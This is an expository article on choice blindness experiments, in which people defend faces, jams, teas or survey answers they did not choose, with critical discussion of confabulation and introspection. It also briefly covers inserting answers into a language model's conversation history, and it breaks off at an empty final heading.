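# Choice blindness: experiments in which people defend answers they did not give

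## What choice blindness is and how it is tested

In one test of choice blindness, an experimenter shows a man two photographs of women's faces and asks which he finds more attractive. He points to one. The experimenter lays both photographs face down, slides one over and asks him to pick it up and explain his choice. The photograph he picks up shows the woman he did not choose. He says that she is radiant, that he would rather have approached her at a bar than the other one, and that he likes her earrings, though the woman he pointed to wore none.

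Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* retells this answer from a 2005 study by Petter Johansson and Lars Hall of Lund University in Sweden and two colleagues. They called the effect choice blindness. Psychologists have since looked for it in choices between jams, voices, gambles and political positions. Philosophers are interested in it because the explanations people give for their choices are a main source of evidence about what people believe and want.

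### What the experimenter can observe

Choice blindness is the failure to report that an outcome presented as one's own choice is not what one chose. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) also describes it as a failure to report the substitution spontaneously. The Lund group's first paper, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), makes the stronger claim that people may "fail to notice a radical change to the outcome of their choice". Experimenters can hear whether someone reports a switch, but they have to infer whether that person noticed it, and much of the later dispute is about that inference.

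In a manipulated trial, the experimenter secretly switches the chosen option or alters a recorded answer. Experimenters usually mix a few manipulated trials into a larger number of ordinary ones, because a person who catches one switch becomes suspicious and starts checking. For the same reason, Johansson and colleagues also calculated their results without the trials that followed a participant's first detection.

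A detection is concurrent if the participant objects to the switch or corrects it when it happens, and retrospective if he says only afterwards, when questioned, that something was wrong. The number of retrospective detections depends heavily on the questioning. Johansson's doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness* (2006), describes the interview that followed the face trials. The experimenter first asked what the participant thought of the experiment, then whether anything in it had seemed odd, then whether there was anything strange about the pictures. Participants who still suspected nothing were told about a supposed future experiment with secret switches and asked whether they would notice one. Of those who had missed every switch, 84% thought they would. The experimenter then revealed that photographs had been switched, and anyone who now claimed to have noticed something could sort through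 them and pick out the switched ones. If the interview had stopped after the first question about oddness, the whole study would have recorded only one retrospective detection.

A detection rate means little unless one knows whether it counts switches people noticed at the time or those they reported only afterward. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, a study of people who had made an eyewitness identification, participants caught 18.9% of 238 switches on the spot and reported another 36.6% only in retrospect. The effect looks very large if only the immediate detections count, and fairly modest if both do. Both counts can also be inaccurate, because people who have just learned of the trick have a motive to say they suspected it all along, and people who did suspect it may have had reasons to keep quiet.

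In covert detection, a person notices the switch when it happens but does not say so. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that experimenters never ask participants to report mismatches, since asking would reveal the manipulation. A participant who notices the switch may think that he pressed the wrong key, hesitate to accuse the experimenter of cheating, or not care which picture he ends up with. There is a parallel in research on inattentional blindness, where people fail to report a plainly visible object because their attention is elsewhere. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports that people tend to say they noticed nothing unusual, yet those who say this can still do better than chance when they have to guess the object's colour or position.

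The man with the earrings also gave a reason. Such a reason is usually called a confabulation, a sincere explanation that does not describe what actually led to the choice. Because a confabulation is sincere, it is not a lie, so Scientific American's joke about his answer, "Pants on fire", misdescribes him unless he had spotted the switch and was playing along. In that case he was being polite or evasive, and his answer is not evidence of how well he knows his own mind.

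An attitude is a person's evaluation of an issue or object, which these studies mostly measure with a rating. Introspection is finding out about one's own mental states in a way that an observer cannot. If the man knows why he liked a face only by looking at the photograph and working out what a man like him would probably like about it, he has not introspected, because anybody at the table could have done the same.

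### Stockings, doors and card tricks

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that this last possibility is how people generally answer questions about why they did something. On their account, people often cannot observe the process that led from a stimulus to their response. They still answer fluently, using theories about behaviour that they share with everyone else to judge what would be a plausible cause of such a response. Their answers will often be correct, because the plausible cause is often the real one, but an onlooker could guess correctly in the same way.

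Their best-known evidence comes from a clothing display, where they posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. The experimenters discovered the effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence people with the smell of the garments.

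A less famous study in the same paper bears more directly on the claim about plausible causes. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students got a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene. Yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had added to the impact, and students who had not read it predicted nearly the same thing. Those who had read the passage were not visibly better at judging its effect than those who were guessing.

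Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged the weak points in their evidence. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may have been only one cause among several, in which case a shopper who named another cause was not wrong. And none of the studies could show that people are never able to observe their own thinking. A recent philosophical article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), goes further and denies that the stocking study is evidence against introspection. It argues that sceptics have confused a mental process with its causes, and that only the process itself is a proper target of introspection. A shopper might know what it was like to compare the stockings and choose a pair, without knowing that the layout of the table had influenced the comparison. That seems a fair point about the word "introspection", but the study still counts against the ordinary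 assumption that people who are asked why they chose something can say what made the difference.

A more important problem for later research was that the position effect shows up only in the totals. Some shoppers would have picked the right-hand pair wherever it lay, and nobody can tell which ones. A woman who said that the fabric felt finer may really have had that impression and chosen the pair for that reason. The same problem applies to another of the 1977 studies, in which learning word pairs such as "ocean-moon" made students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%, so about half of the cued students who gave a target answer would have given it anyway. If one of them explained that his mother uses Tide, that could be the true reason.

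The Lund group got round this problem partly by drawing on vision research. Change blindness is the failure to notice a change in a scene when a visual disturbance accompanies it. Without the disturbance, people spot the same change at once. In a 1998 study by Simons and Levin, which Johansson describes, an experimenter stopped people on a university campus to ask for directions. Two men carrying a door then walked between the two speakers, and behind the door the experimenter changed places with one of the carriers. Only 7 of the 15 people giving directions noticed that they were now talking to somebody else. However, they had no reason to study the stranger's face, and it didn't matter to them who he was. Johansson and his colleagues wanted to know what happens when the change is to something a person has just examined, compared with an alternative and chosen. Their first version of the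 experiment ran on a computer and used abstract patterns instead of faces, with a 50-millisecond flash of the screen to hide the switch.

For the face-to-face version, a professional magician, Peter Rosengren, taught the researchers a technique called black art, which hides a black object against a black background. In a manipulated trial, the experimenter holds two cards in each hand, with the other face on a card hidden behind the visible one. The visible card has a black back, and the tabletop is also black. When the experimenter lays the cards down and slides the "chosen" one across, only the hidden card moves. The front card stays where it is, practically invisible, until the experimenter's sleeve sweeps it away. Johansson notes that this reverses the magician's purpose, since a card trick fails if the audience forgets which card the volunteer picked, whereas the experiment works only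 when the participant does not object.

### What the switch adds

With the switch, a researcher only needs to know which face the person chose, not why he preferred it, which nobody could establish for any single shopper. Suppose someone points to a blond woman, receives the photograph of a dark-haired one, and says he chose her for her dark hair. That cannot have been his reason, because the woman he chose was blond. The researcher can conclude this from one person's answer, without averaging across people.

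The method can also reveal accurate reasons for the original choice. Johansson and colleagues found that some participants, holding a photograph of a solemn woman they had not chosen, raised no objection and said they had chosen her because she smiled. The woman they had actually chosen was smiling. Such a reason must come from the original choice, even though the photograph in the participant's hand contradicts it.

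Researchers can tell whether a reason refers to the face the participant chose or the one shown after the switch only if it mentions a feature that just one of the faces has. An answer like "She has a nice nose" could refer to either.

### Three claims that can come apart

Popular accounts tend to combine three separate claims: that people do not notice the switch, that the reasons they give do not come from the original choice, and that their attitude changes, so that they come to prefer what they were at first only told they preferred. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false, and later evidence has different implications for each.

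A woman might pick a smiling face without earrings and be handed a solemn one with earrings. If she doesn't notice, says she liked the smile, and picks the smiling woman again a week later, only the claim about noticing is true of her. If she sees the switch but praises the earrings to avoid embarrassing the experimenter, and picks the smiling woman again the next week, only the claim about reasons is true. Her answer is not even a confabulation, since she knows it is made up. If she objects at once and explains accurately what she liked about the smiling face, but comes to like the solemn one after a longer look, only the claim about attitude change is true.

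The first of these cases also occurs with written material. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot replies, then showed them the reply they had rejected, labelled as their selection. Participants did not object to 91% of the switches. Raters who did not know which reply a participant had picked then judged which reply each justification referred to. Some justifications fit the switched reply, some were too vague to place, and some fit the reply the participant had originally chosen. Wu interprets this last group as a sign of implicit memory, but allows that it could equally be covert detection. Either way, participants who did not object to a switch did not always invent a reason for it.

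The claims also bear on different questions. The third matters most for how stable people's beliefs are, so Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) tested it in a separate study, *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, which examined whether the reversals carry over into later choices and ratings. The second bears on how well people know their own reasons. Most headlines report only the number of objections, which is direct evidence only for the first claim, and imperfect evidence even for that.

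### The record a language model works from

Researchers have also applied the method to language models, the systems behind chatbots, where the switch works differently. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the tokens processed so far determine a standard model's state, which in turn determines the scores used to pick the next token. In his example, a user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked for its number, the model says 7. If the user repeats the game with all randomness switched off until that last reply, the model reaches the reply in exactly the same state every time, yet its answers can differ, so it had not settled on 7 when it wrote "DONE".

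The text of the conversation is also the model's record of what it answered earlier. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, explains that by default a developer sends the full conversation history with every request, and that "Earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude." A researcher can therefore add an inserted answer, which is text in the model's own turn that the model never generated. Researchers often call this a prefill, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes prefilling as "effectively putting words in its mouth". Anthropic uses "prefill" only for text at the very end of the history that the model has to continue, a feature its newer models no longer accept.

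Instead of inserting a false answer into the conversation, a researcher can use misattribution, which means telling a person or a model in the next message that it gave an answer it did not give. The model's real answer is still in the conversation, so the model can notice the error by rereading it. If the researcher inserts a false answer, the model can't check it this way because the text it would reread has been changed. The card trick used with people differs from this kind of editing because it swaps the photograph in a person's hand but doesn't alter their memory of the first face.

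## Swapped faces, jam and tea, and the reasons people gave

In their 2005 study, Johansson and colleagues tried the card trick on 120 people, some of them students, who believed the study was about choice and facial attractiveness. Each person looked at 15 pairs of greyscale photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. The experimenter asked for reasons after six of these choices, and he had switched the photograph in three of them, always the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs. Participants knew beforehand that they would have to explain some of their choices, but not which ones, so they had some motive to think about each choice.

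The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly. The other 118 went through 354 manipulated trials and objected at once in 46 of them, or 13%. Detections reported in the interview afterwards bring the total to 26%. This is an upper limit because the researchers counted any switched photograph that someone picked out at the end as a possible detection, even if that person also picked out some that had not been switched.

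When participants picked up a photograph, nobody asked them whether it was the right one. Johansson and colleagues accept that asking would probably have produced more detections, and have no doubt that most people would have spotted the switches immediately if the task had been to look for them. They left the question out to imitate ordinary choices, in which people seldom receive the wrong thing and seldom check. The 26% figure therefore estimates how often people report a switch they have no reason to expect, not how well they can tell the faces apart.

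### Trials after the first detection

The 26% detection rate includes switches that people caught after an earlier detection had made them suspicious. When Johansson and colleagues left out every trial after a participant's first detection, the rate fell significantly, but their other conclusions stayed the same. The correction matters more when there are more switches. In an earlier computer version with five switches per person, it lowered the rate from 32% to 20%.

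The corrected rate is also biased, though. Suppose that half of a group always notice a switch, the other half never do, and suspicion plays no part. With three switches each, the group catches 50%. If the researchers discard the trials after each person's first detection, every observant person contributes one trial and every unobservant person contributes three, so the rate drops to 25% even though nobody has behaved differently. Real people presumably differ less sharply, but any such differences will tend to make the corrected rate too low, while the uncorrected rate tends to be too high. Measuring the share of people who catch the first switch they meet would avoid both problems.

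### More time, and less similar faces

The researchers gave people two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair. Detection did not differ significantly between two and five seconds, but it was higher with unlimited time. Most people in the two-second groups said afterwards that they had had enough time to choose, and the faces people picked were distributed in the same way with or without a time limit, which suggests that the limits had not simply rushed them. Even people who had unlimited time and a dissimilar pair caught no more than 27% of the switches on the spot.

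The researchers found no effect of how similar the two faces were. Fifteen independent raters had scored the pairs from 1 (very dissimilar) to 10 (very similar), and the researchers built one set with an average of 5.7 and another with an average of 3.4. Johansson and colleagues take the lack of an effect as a sign that choice blindness is robust, because they find it hard to imagine anyone confusing the faces in the dissimilar set. But each set contained only three pairs, so an oddity in one pair could easily hide a moderate effect. Their later study with jam and tea did find an effect of similarity.

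### Rating the reasons

If people explain a choice by recalling what led to it, they should have trouble explaining a choice they never made. They should give more blank answers, with less detail, less enthusiasm and more doubt. To test this, Johansson and colleagues gave transcripts of the answers to raters who did not know which ones followed a switch. Three raters judged simple features such as laughter and verb tense. Another three scored each answer from 1 to 5 for emotional engagement, detail and how certain the speaker seemed.

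The scores for real and switched choices did not differ on any of the three scales. After a switch, people were no more likely to be unable to give a reason, they did not laugh more, and they used the past tense no more or less often. The scores also lay near the middle of the scale, so the researchers could rule out that everyone had been too bored to give reasons that could be compared.

The one difference was that people commented on their own choice more often after a switch, typically by questioning their motives. Only 5% of the answers to switched choices contained such a comment, so we can't infer much about the typical participant from this difference, but it would be expected if a few people had partly noticed that something was wrong.

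The answers were also very short, averaging 33 characters for real choices and 38 for switched ones, or six or seven words. An answer like "She has a nice nose and kind eyes" gives a rater very little evidence of how certain or emotionally engaged the speaker was. Two answers this short could get the same scores even if they came from quite different trains of thought.

The raters also compared each explanation of a switched choice with the two photographs, looking for features that only one of the faces had. The researchers kept a classification only if all three raters agreed. Some answers fitted only the face the participant had rejected, some fitted only the face he had chosen, and the rest could have been about either. Johansson and colleagues arranged the answers on a rough scale from confabulation to truth. They placed "I simply love this girl" closer to confabulation than "I don't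 know", because a declaration of love is harder to reconcile with having just rejected her. That ordering seems reasonable, but it is a judgment about plausibility, and the experiment gives clear evidence only for the answers at the two ends.

The raters could not do the same for real choices. When a man picks a photograph of a smiling woman, receives that photograph and says he liked her smile, his answer fits whether he is remembering what attracted him or looking at the photograph and finding something to like. Switching the photographs makes it possible to catch some false reasons, but only in the trials where the switch happens.

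### Counting words

Untrained raters might miss differences that a closer analysis would pick up, so Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) examined a new set of answers in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*. Eighty people each judged 15 pairs of faces, with four seconds per pair and three switches, and detected 27.5% of the switches. Excluding the detected switches and some failed recordings left 228 answers about real choices and 163 about switched ones. In one condition the experimenter said as little as possible, and the answers averaged 20 words. In the other he nodded, smiled and asked things like "what else did you think of?" for up to a minute, and the answers averaged 97 words.

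The researchers looked for every sign they thought might reveal a confabulation. They counted hedges, such as the Swedish words for "perhaps" and "I think", as well as silences longer than half a second, filler sounds and laughter. They counted pronouns because liars refer to themselves less often than people telling the truth. They also measured the length and variety of the words, on the theory that inventing a reason might take more mental effort than recalling one and that people under strain speak more simply.

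Two of more than 30 measures differed significantly between real and switched choices, and only in the long answers. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words after a real choice and 7.8% after a switched one, and positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. Both differences are in the expected direction, since people should say more, and nicer things, about a face they actually preferred. But with this many comparisons, chance alone can produce two or three significant results. Neither difference is significant after a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests increases.

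Johansson and colleagues add that neither difference appeared when they went back to the answers from 2005. This is limited evidence against the differences, because the 2005 answers were short, and the differences did not appear in the short answers from 2006 either. Nobody had tested whether they would appear again in long answers.

In the short answers, silent pauses were twice as frequent after a switch and laughter almost twice as frequent, though neither difference was statistically significant. Every measure of hedging, hesitation and laughter was equal or somewhat higher for switched choices, in both short and long answers. These measures overlap and come from the same speakers, so they are not ten independent signs of unease. The comparison is also imprecise. Hedges made up 6.0% of the words in short answers about real choices and 6.5% in those about switched ones. Given the spread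 in the data, this result is compatible with a true hedging rate anywhere from about a third lower to about 50% higher after a switch.

The last method, latent semantic analysis, did not require the researchers to guess in advance which words would matter. It gives each word a position in an abstract space, with words that appear in similar contexts close together. The researchers built a 150-dimensional space from a million words of Swedish text and placed each answer at the average position of its words. They then measured the distance between the average position of the answers about real choices and that of the answers about switched ones. To test whether that distance was larger than expected by chance, they shuffled the answers into two random piles 200 times and measured the distance between the piles each time. Johansson's thesis reports that the real and switched answers were no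 further apart than the random piles (p = 0.82).

Because the method might have been too blunt to detect any difference, the researchers ran the same test on men's and women's answers. These did differ (p = 0.002), and the word counts had already shown more than twenty differences between the sexes. The method can therefore find some differences in answers like these, and its failure to find one between real and switched choices makes a large difference in vocabulary unlikely. But averaging the words of an answer discards their order and most of their logic. More importantly, the truth of a reason does not depend on its vocabulary. "I liked her earrings" has the same position in the space whether the speaker chose the woman with earrings or the one without.

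### Are ordinary reasons confabulated too?

Johansson and colleagues suggested in 2005 that if nobody can tell the reasons for switched choices from the reasons for real ones, then perhaps people make up both, and "confabulation could be seen to be the norm". Johansson argues in his thesis that since at least some of the reasons for switched choices are confabulated, and the two kinds of reasons look alike, the same mechanism may be responsible for both.

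After a switch, people failed to give a reason no more often than when they explained a choice they had really made. If people normally explained a choice by consulting a memory of what moved them, they should have struggled, because that memory would contain nothing about the dark hair or the earrings of the woman in the switched photograph. So people can produce a reason without having such a memory, and without noticing that they lack one. A person's fluency and confidence are therefore weak evidence that his stated reason is the true one, even when the choice was really his.

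The further inference, that similar answers come from a common process, is much weaker. Two men asked what they had for breakfast yesterday might both say "porridge", one because he remembers it and the other because he has porridge every day, though he remembers nothing about yesterday's. Both may be equally sure, and a reader couldn't tell from a transcript which of them was remembering.

Data from research on lying support the same point. Johansson and colleagues cite work in which software was used to distinguish true statements from deliberate lies by their wording, with measures much like their own. It was right about 60 to 65% of the time, and untrained people did no better than chance. They cite this to emphasize how similar their own two sets of answers are, since they doubt that software could do even that well with them. But people know whether they are lying. If wording barely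 separates lying from telling the truth despite that difference, a failure to find differences in wording tells us little about whether real and switched reasons have the same origin.

The answers about switched choices are also a mixture of confabulations and accurate descriptions of the original choice, and many could be either. If many of the ambiguous answers describe the original choice, they will make the switched answers as a group look more like the real ones, even if the confabulations are distinctive. Johansson and colleagues consider the extreme possibility that people always describe their original choice. They rightly reject it because the answers often suit the photograph in the person's hand and sometimes fit only that photograph. But their own 2005 study supports a mixture, since it found answers of both kinds.

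Even if one process produced all the answers, ordinary reasons might not be confabulated, because a confabulation has to misdescribe what led to the choice, and the same process can do that in some cases and not others. Suppose everyone explains a choice by looking at the photograph and working out what they like about it. This will often give a false reason after a switch, because the photograph shows the wrong face, but it will often give a true one when there was no switch, because whatever attracted the person is still visible. People would then have no special access to their reasons, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, but they would still be right much of the time.

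Johansson proposed an experiment in which the experimenter would return the picture the participant chose, with earrings or a smile added. The participant would then have a genuine preference for the woman in the picture, and only the added detail would be new. If people mentioned the added earrings as often as they mention earrings that were there from the start, that would be good evidence that they take their reasons from the picture in front of them even when they get the face they chose. If they rarely mentioned the added earrings, that would suggest that the original choice limits what they say.

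The researchers were more careful than some readers, who took the results to be about introspection in general. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2021) note that choice blindness is often described as a form of confabulation. In a commentary published with the 2006 paper, James Moore and Patrick Haggard of University College London wrote that the method suggests our introspections are confabulatory. The Lund group replied that their results suggest only that introspections about some decisions may sometimes be confabulatory. They said that whether ordinary reasons also contain confabulation was a harder hypothesis, which they had yet to test. They would have preferred to find clear differences between the reasons people gave for real choices and for swapped ones, because these might have provided a way to recognize a truthful report.

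Moore and Haggard also distinguished knowing what one is doing from knowing why. They cite a study in which surgeons applied a weak electric current to a brain area involved in preparing movements. Patients felt an urge to make a particular movement, and with a stronger current they made it. Moore and Haggard infer that people's sense of their own actions comes at least partly from the processes that produce those actions, and so is not a story they tell themselves afterwards. They think reasons are easier to distort, because people explain their own behaviour much as they explain why a tree fell down. This fits the face studies well, since a person can know that he pointed to the left-hand photograph and still be wrong about why he chose it.

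They had two further doubts. Participants may have suspected a switch but been unwilling to tell the experimenter, and few people care deeply which of two strangers is prettier. The Lund group answered the first doubt by pointing to how surprised participants were when they learned of the trick. They answered the second by noting that Haggard's own experiments had people watch a revolving clock hand and report when they felt the urge to move a finger. They also described a study they had run outside the laboratory.

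### Jam and tea at the supermarket

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, set up a tasting stand in a supermarket in Lund and posed as consultants checking the quality of the shop's jam and tea. They recruited 180 shoppers aged 16 to 80 and lost three of them to recording problems. Each shopper compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell. The researchers switched either the jam or the tea, never both, so suspicion from an earlier detection could not inflate the results and they did not need to discard any later trials.

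To swap the jams, the experimenters used two special jars, each made of two small containers glued together at the bottom, with a lid at either end and a paper wrapper to hide the join. Each jar held the first jam at one end and the second at the other, and the two jars started with different ends up. The shopper tasted a spoonful from the first jar. While one experimenter asked her to rate it, the other screwed the lid back on and put the jar down upside down. They did the same with the second jar. The shopper then named her favourite, tasted again from the jar she had picked and explained why she liked it better, but the jam now on top was the one she had rejected.

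Shoppers objected on the spot in 14.4% of the switched jam trials and 13.8% of the switched tea trials. In another 6.2% of the jam trials and 6.9% of the tea trials, they said at the end of the session that they had noticed. Hall and colleagues also counted a kind of detection that the face study did not. In 12.4% of the jam trials and 11.5% of the tea trials, the shopper remarked that the sample seemed stronger, weaker or sweeter the second time, but did not conclude that it was a different product. The three kinds of detection together total 33.3% for jam and 32.2% for tea.

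It is debatable whether the remarks about sweetness belong in the total. These shoppers noticed a change, so they partly detected the switch. But they apparently attributed it to the slight variation people expect when they taste something twice. They did not recognize that they had received the jam they liked less, and that failure is what defines choice blindness. Without these shoppers, the totals would be about 21% for both products.

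In a pilot test, very few people noticed switches between similar products, so the main study used one moderately similar pair and two of the most dissimilar pairs available. The most similar pair was blackcurrant and blueberry for jam, and apple pie and honey for tea. The least similar was cinnamon-apple and grapefruit for jam, and mango and aniseed-flavoured Pernod for tea. For both products, shoppers detected significantly more switches in the least similar pair than in the most similar one. Even in the least similar pairs, they objected at once to no more than a fifth of the switches and detected fewer than half by any measure.

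The contrast with faces is puzzling, because the two sets of faces were further apart in rated similarity than the jams were. Hall and colleagues suggest that names may play a part. A shopper who thinks "grapefruit" while tasting has a word to remember and will be surprised if the next spoonful is cinnamon, whereas a stranger's face is hard to sum up in a word. They had not tested this, and it is doubtful that similarity ratings for faces can be compared with ratings for jam.

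After explaining their choice, shoppers rated how easy it had been to tell the two samples apart, averaging 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea. The ratings suggest that shoppers didn't miss switches simply because the samples seemed alike. People who had missed a switch gave much the same ratings as people whose samples had not been switched, and were just as confident in their choice. For tea, however, Johansson's thesis, which summarizes an earlier version of the study, reports that people found the samples easier to tell apart when there had been no switch. In the published version, that difference falls just short of statistical significance. Perhaps the second smell blurred some people's memory of the first.

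The researchers expected people to pay more attention if something was at stake, so they promised half of the shoppers the product they chose as a gift. This had no effect for jam, and for tea it had the opposite of the predicted effect. Shoppers who expected a gift detected 19.6% of the tea switches, compared with 46.3% for the others. Hall and colleagues think some of the people without a gift most likely claimed to have noticed when they had not, although they allow that a gift might have made people more obliging and less willing to complain. The overall detection rate for tea is too high if the first explanation is right, and too low if the second is. Under either explanation, the number of detections seems to depend on how people feel about speaking up as well as on what they smelled. The difference could also be due to chance, since the gift had no effect for jam.

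This weakens but doesn't overturn Hall and colleagues' case against covert detection. They point out that people had little reason to feel awkward about saying a second taste was different, and that they revealed the trick before asking whether people had noticed, which should encourage false claims of detection more than false denials. The equal confidence ratings also support them, because a shopper who had quietly noticed the wrong jam might sound less sure, though someone pretending that nothing is wrong may well pretend to be confident too. Measurements that don't rely on what people are willing to say, such as pupil size, give more direct evidence.

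The jam study only partly answers Moore and Haggard on the question of importance. It shows that choice blindness can occur outside the laboratory and with things other than faces, even when people expect to take the product home. But choosing a jam is still a minor decision. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that anyone would notice a stranger in place of their spouse at the altar, and that many choices fall between these two in importance.

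### Versions on a screen

Psychologists have also tried the switch with voices and with objects that people explore by touch. The Lund group's other early versions all ran on a computer. Two pictures appeared for a second and a half, a beep sounded, and participants moved the cursor towards the one they preferred. In a manipulated trial, the pictures changed places during a brief flash of the screen, so the cursor arrived at the wrong one. Most people felt that a second and a half was long enough to make a proper choice. One participant, an architecture student with very strong views about symmetry and which colours go together, refused to believe the switches could have happened when Johansson told her about them.

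The detection rates in these early studies, without the correction for earlier detections, were as follows.

| Choice between | People in the analysis | Detected at once | Detected by any measure | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns on a screen | 20 | not given separately | 19% | Johansson |
| Women's faces on a screen | 20 | not given separately | 12% | Johansson |
| Women's faces on a screen, both rated afterwards | 20 | not given separately | 39% | Johansson |
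| Women's faces on a screen, with reasons | 22 | not given separately | 32% | Johansson and colleagues, 2005 |
| Men's faces on a screen, with reasons | 18 | not given separately | 37% | Johansson and colleagues, 2005 |
| Photographs of women's faces | 118 | 13% | 26% | Johansson and colleagues, 2005 |
| Photographs of women's faces, four seconds | 80 | not given separately | 27.5% | Johansson and colleagues, 2006 |
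| Jam, by taste | 177 for jam and tea together | 14.4% | 33.3% | Hall and colleagues |
| Tea, by smell | 177 for jam and tea together | 13.8% | 32.2% | Hall and colleagues |

The rates run from 12% to 39%, and both extremes come from women's faces on a screen, so the sense involved explains less of the variation than one might expect. Several groups were small, and with 20 people and three switches each, a few observant participants can move the rate by ten percentage points.

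In the on-screen version with men's faces, the researchers tracked participants' eyes and found that they looked at the pictures both before and after choosing. Participants evidently missed the switches even though they were still looking.

The detection rates of 12% and 39% come from two experiments that used the same faces and the same switch. In the first, the face that the participant had supposedly chosen stayed on the screen for a second and a half. In the second, it stayed until he had rated how attractive it was, and then he rated the other face too. After a switch, that other face was the one he had actually picked, presented as the one he had turned down. Johansson thinks the rate was higher in the second experiment most likely because people could compare the two faces explicitly. If so, some people who would have missed the switch in the first experiment remembered enough about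 their choice to catch it when they saw the face they had picked again.

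## Altered survey answers on moral and political questions

One would expect people to notice if their survey answers about state surveillance or illegal immigration were reversed, because they hear arguments about these issues for years and many regard their views as part of who they are. Choosing a jam seems different, since it commits a shopper to little and she has probably never had to defend her taste in jam.

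Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested for choice blindness in 160 people they met in a park. Each person got a clipboard with 12 statements on two pages and rated them from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). For 81 people, the statements were general moral principles, for example that protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The other 79 rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, for example that large-scale government surveillance of e-mail and internet traffic should be forbidden as a means of fighting crime and terrorism.

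The statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued paper slip. The page underneath the slip had the same statements in reversed form, with "permitted" in place of "forbidden". When the participant folded the first page over the back of the clipboard to reach page two, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue there. When he turned back, his ratings were unchanged, but the statements beside them were different. The experimenter asked him to read out and explain three of his answers, two of which were now reversed. To prevent misunderstandings, the experimenter also summed up each answer as a question, for example by asking "so you do agree that" surveillance ought to be permitted.

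Reversing a statement while leaving its rating unchanged has the same effect as changing the rating from r to 10 − r on the 1-to-9 scale. The shift is twice the rating's distance from the midpoint of 5, so a 4 moves by 2 and a 1 moves by 8. Among the reversed answers that people failed to correct, the average rating was 2.8 on the disagreeing side and 7.2 on the agreeing side, so the average shift on each side was 4.4. A 5 does not move, so the researchers dropped 36 neutral answers from the 320 manipulated trials, along with 13 in which the trick had failed.

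Participants corrected somewhat under half of the remaining reversals. They objected at once to about a third of the reversed general principles and reported roughly another tenth in the interview afterwards. They objected at once to about half of the reversed statements on current issues and reported almost no others afterwards. The researchers had expected people to miss more reversals of the abstract principles, which leave room for exceptions, but the totals were similar. Among politically active people, though, those who had rated current issues objected at once more often than those who had rated principles.

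People who objected said that they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. They did not accuse anyone of cheating, and most of them changed the rating to its mirror image. Hall and colleagues had tried to make corrections easy by telling everyone that there was no time limit and promising not to judge or dispute any opinion. Correcting a form is also less awkward than telling an experimenter that he has handed over the wrong photograph, because nearly everybody has ticked a wrong box before. People who accepted an altered answer are therefore less likely than those in the face studies to have noticed the change and said nothing, though some may have.

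In all, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. This figure adds little to the rate per answer, though it sounds more alarming, because someone with an even chance of missing each of two reversals will miss at least one 75% of the time.

### What people argued for

Someone who accepts a reversed answer may have read it carelessly. To test whether people also defended the reversed view, the researchers gave three raters transcripts of the explanations, with the experimenter's words and any explicit mention of the rating's direction removed. The raters did not know which explanations followed a reversal. They judged how strongly each speaker agreed or disagreed with the statement, using the same nine-point scale.

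For unaltered answers, the raters' scores correlated at 0.59 with the participants' own ratings (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). For reversed answers that nobody had corrected, the scores correlated at 0.71 with the reversed ratings. People whose 2 had become an 8 tended to argue strongly for the view they had rejected, while those whose 4 had become a 6 tended to argue for it mildly.

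Three raters also judged which position each explanation supported, and the researchers counted an explanation as support for the reversed position only if all three agreed that it was. By this test, 53% of the participants argued unequivocally against their original view at least once. These arguments are clearer evidence than most of the explanations in the face studies, because an argument for permitting surveillance does not fit the opinion that it should be forbidden.

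The raters could judge only what participants argued for, not whether they believed it. Participants had just read the statement aloud and heard the experimenter repeat it as their opinion. Most adults know some arguments on both sides of a public controversy, so people who accept the position marked on the form as their own can easily produce arguments for it. That would still be a striking failure to consult their own opinions, but they may not have lost those opinions.

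Treating a rating of r on one statement as 10 − r on its reversal also assumes that anyone who disagrees with one must agree with the other. This works well enough for "forbidden" and "permitted", but not for a pair that called it first "morally deplorable" and then "morally commendable" to harbour immigrants whom the government had scheduled to return home. A person who thinks it is neither can disagree with both statements. If he gave "deplorable" a 3, he has no reason to correct a 3 beside "commendable".

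If this gap explained much of the acceptance, people should have corrected the surveillance reversal more often than the immigration one. Hall and colleagues found no differences between the statements, but with an average of about 34 reversals per statement, they could only have detected a large difference. The gap also can't explain why some people went on to argue for the opposite view. Because of the gap, the share of accepted reversals probably somewhat overstates how often people contradicted themselves.

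### From survey answers to voting intentions

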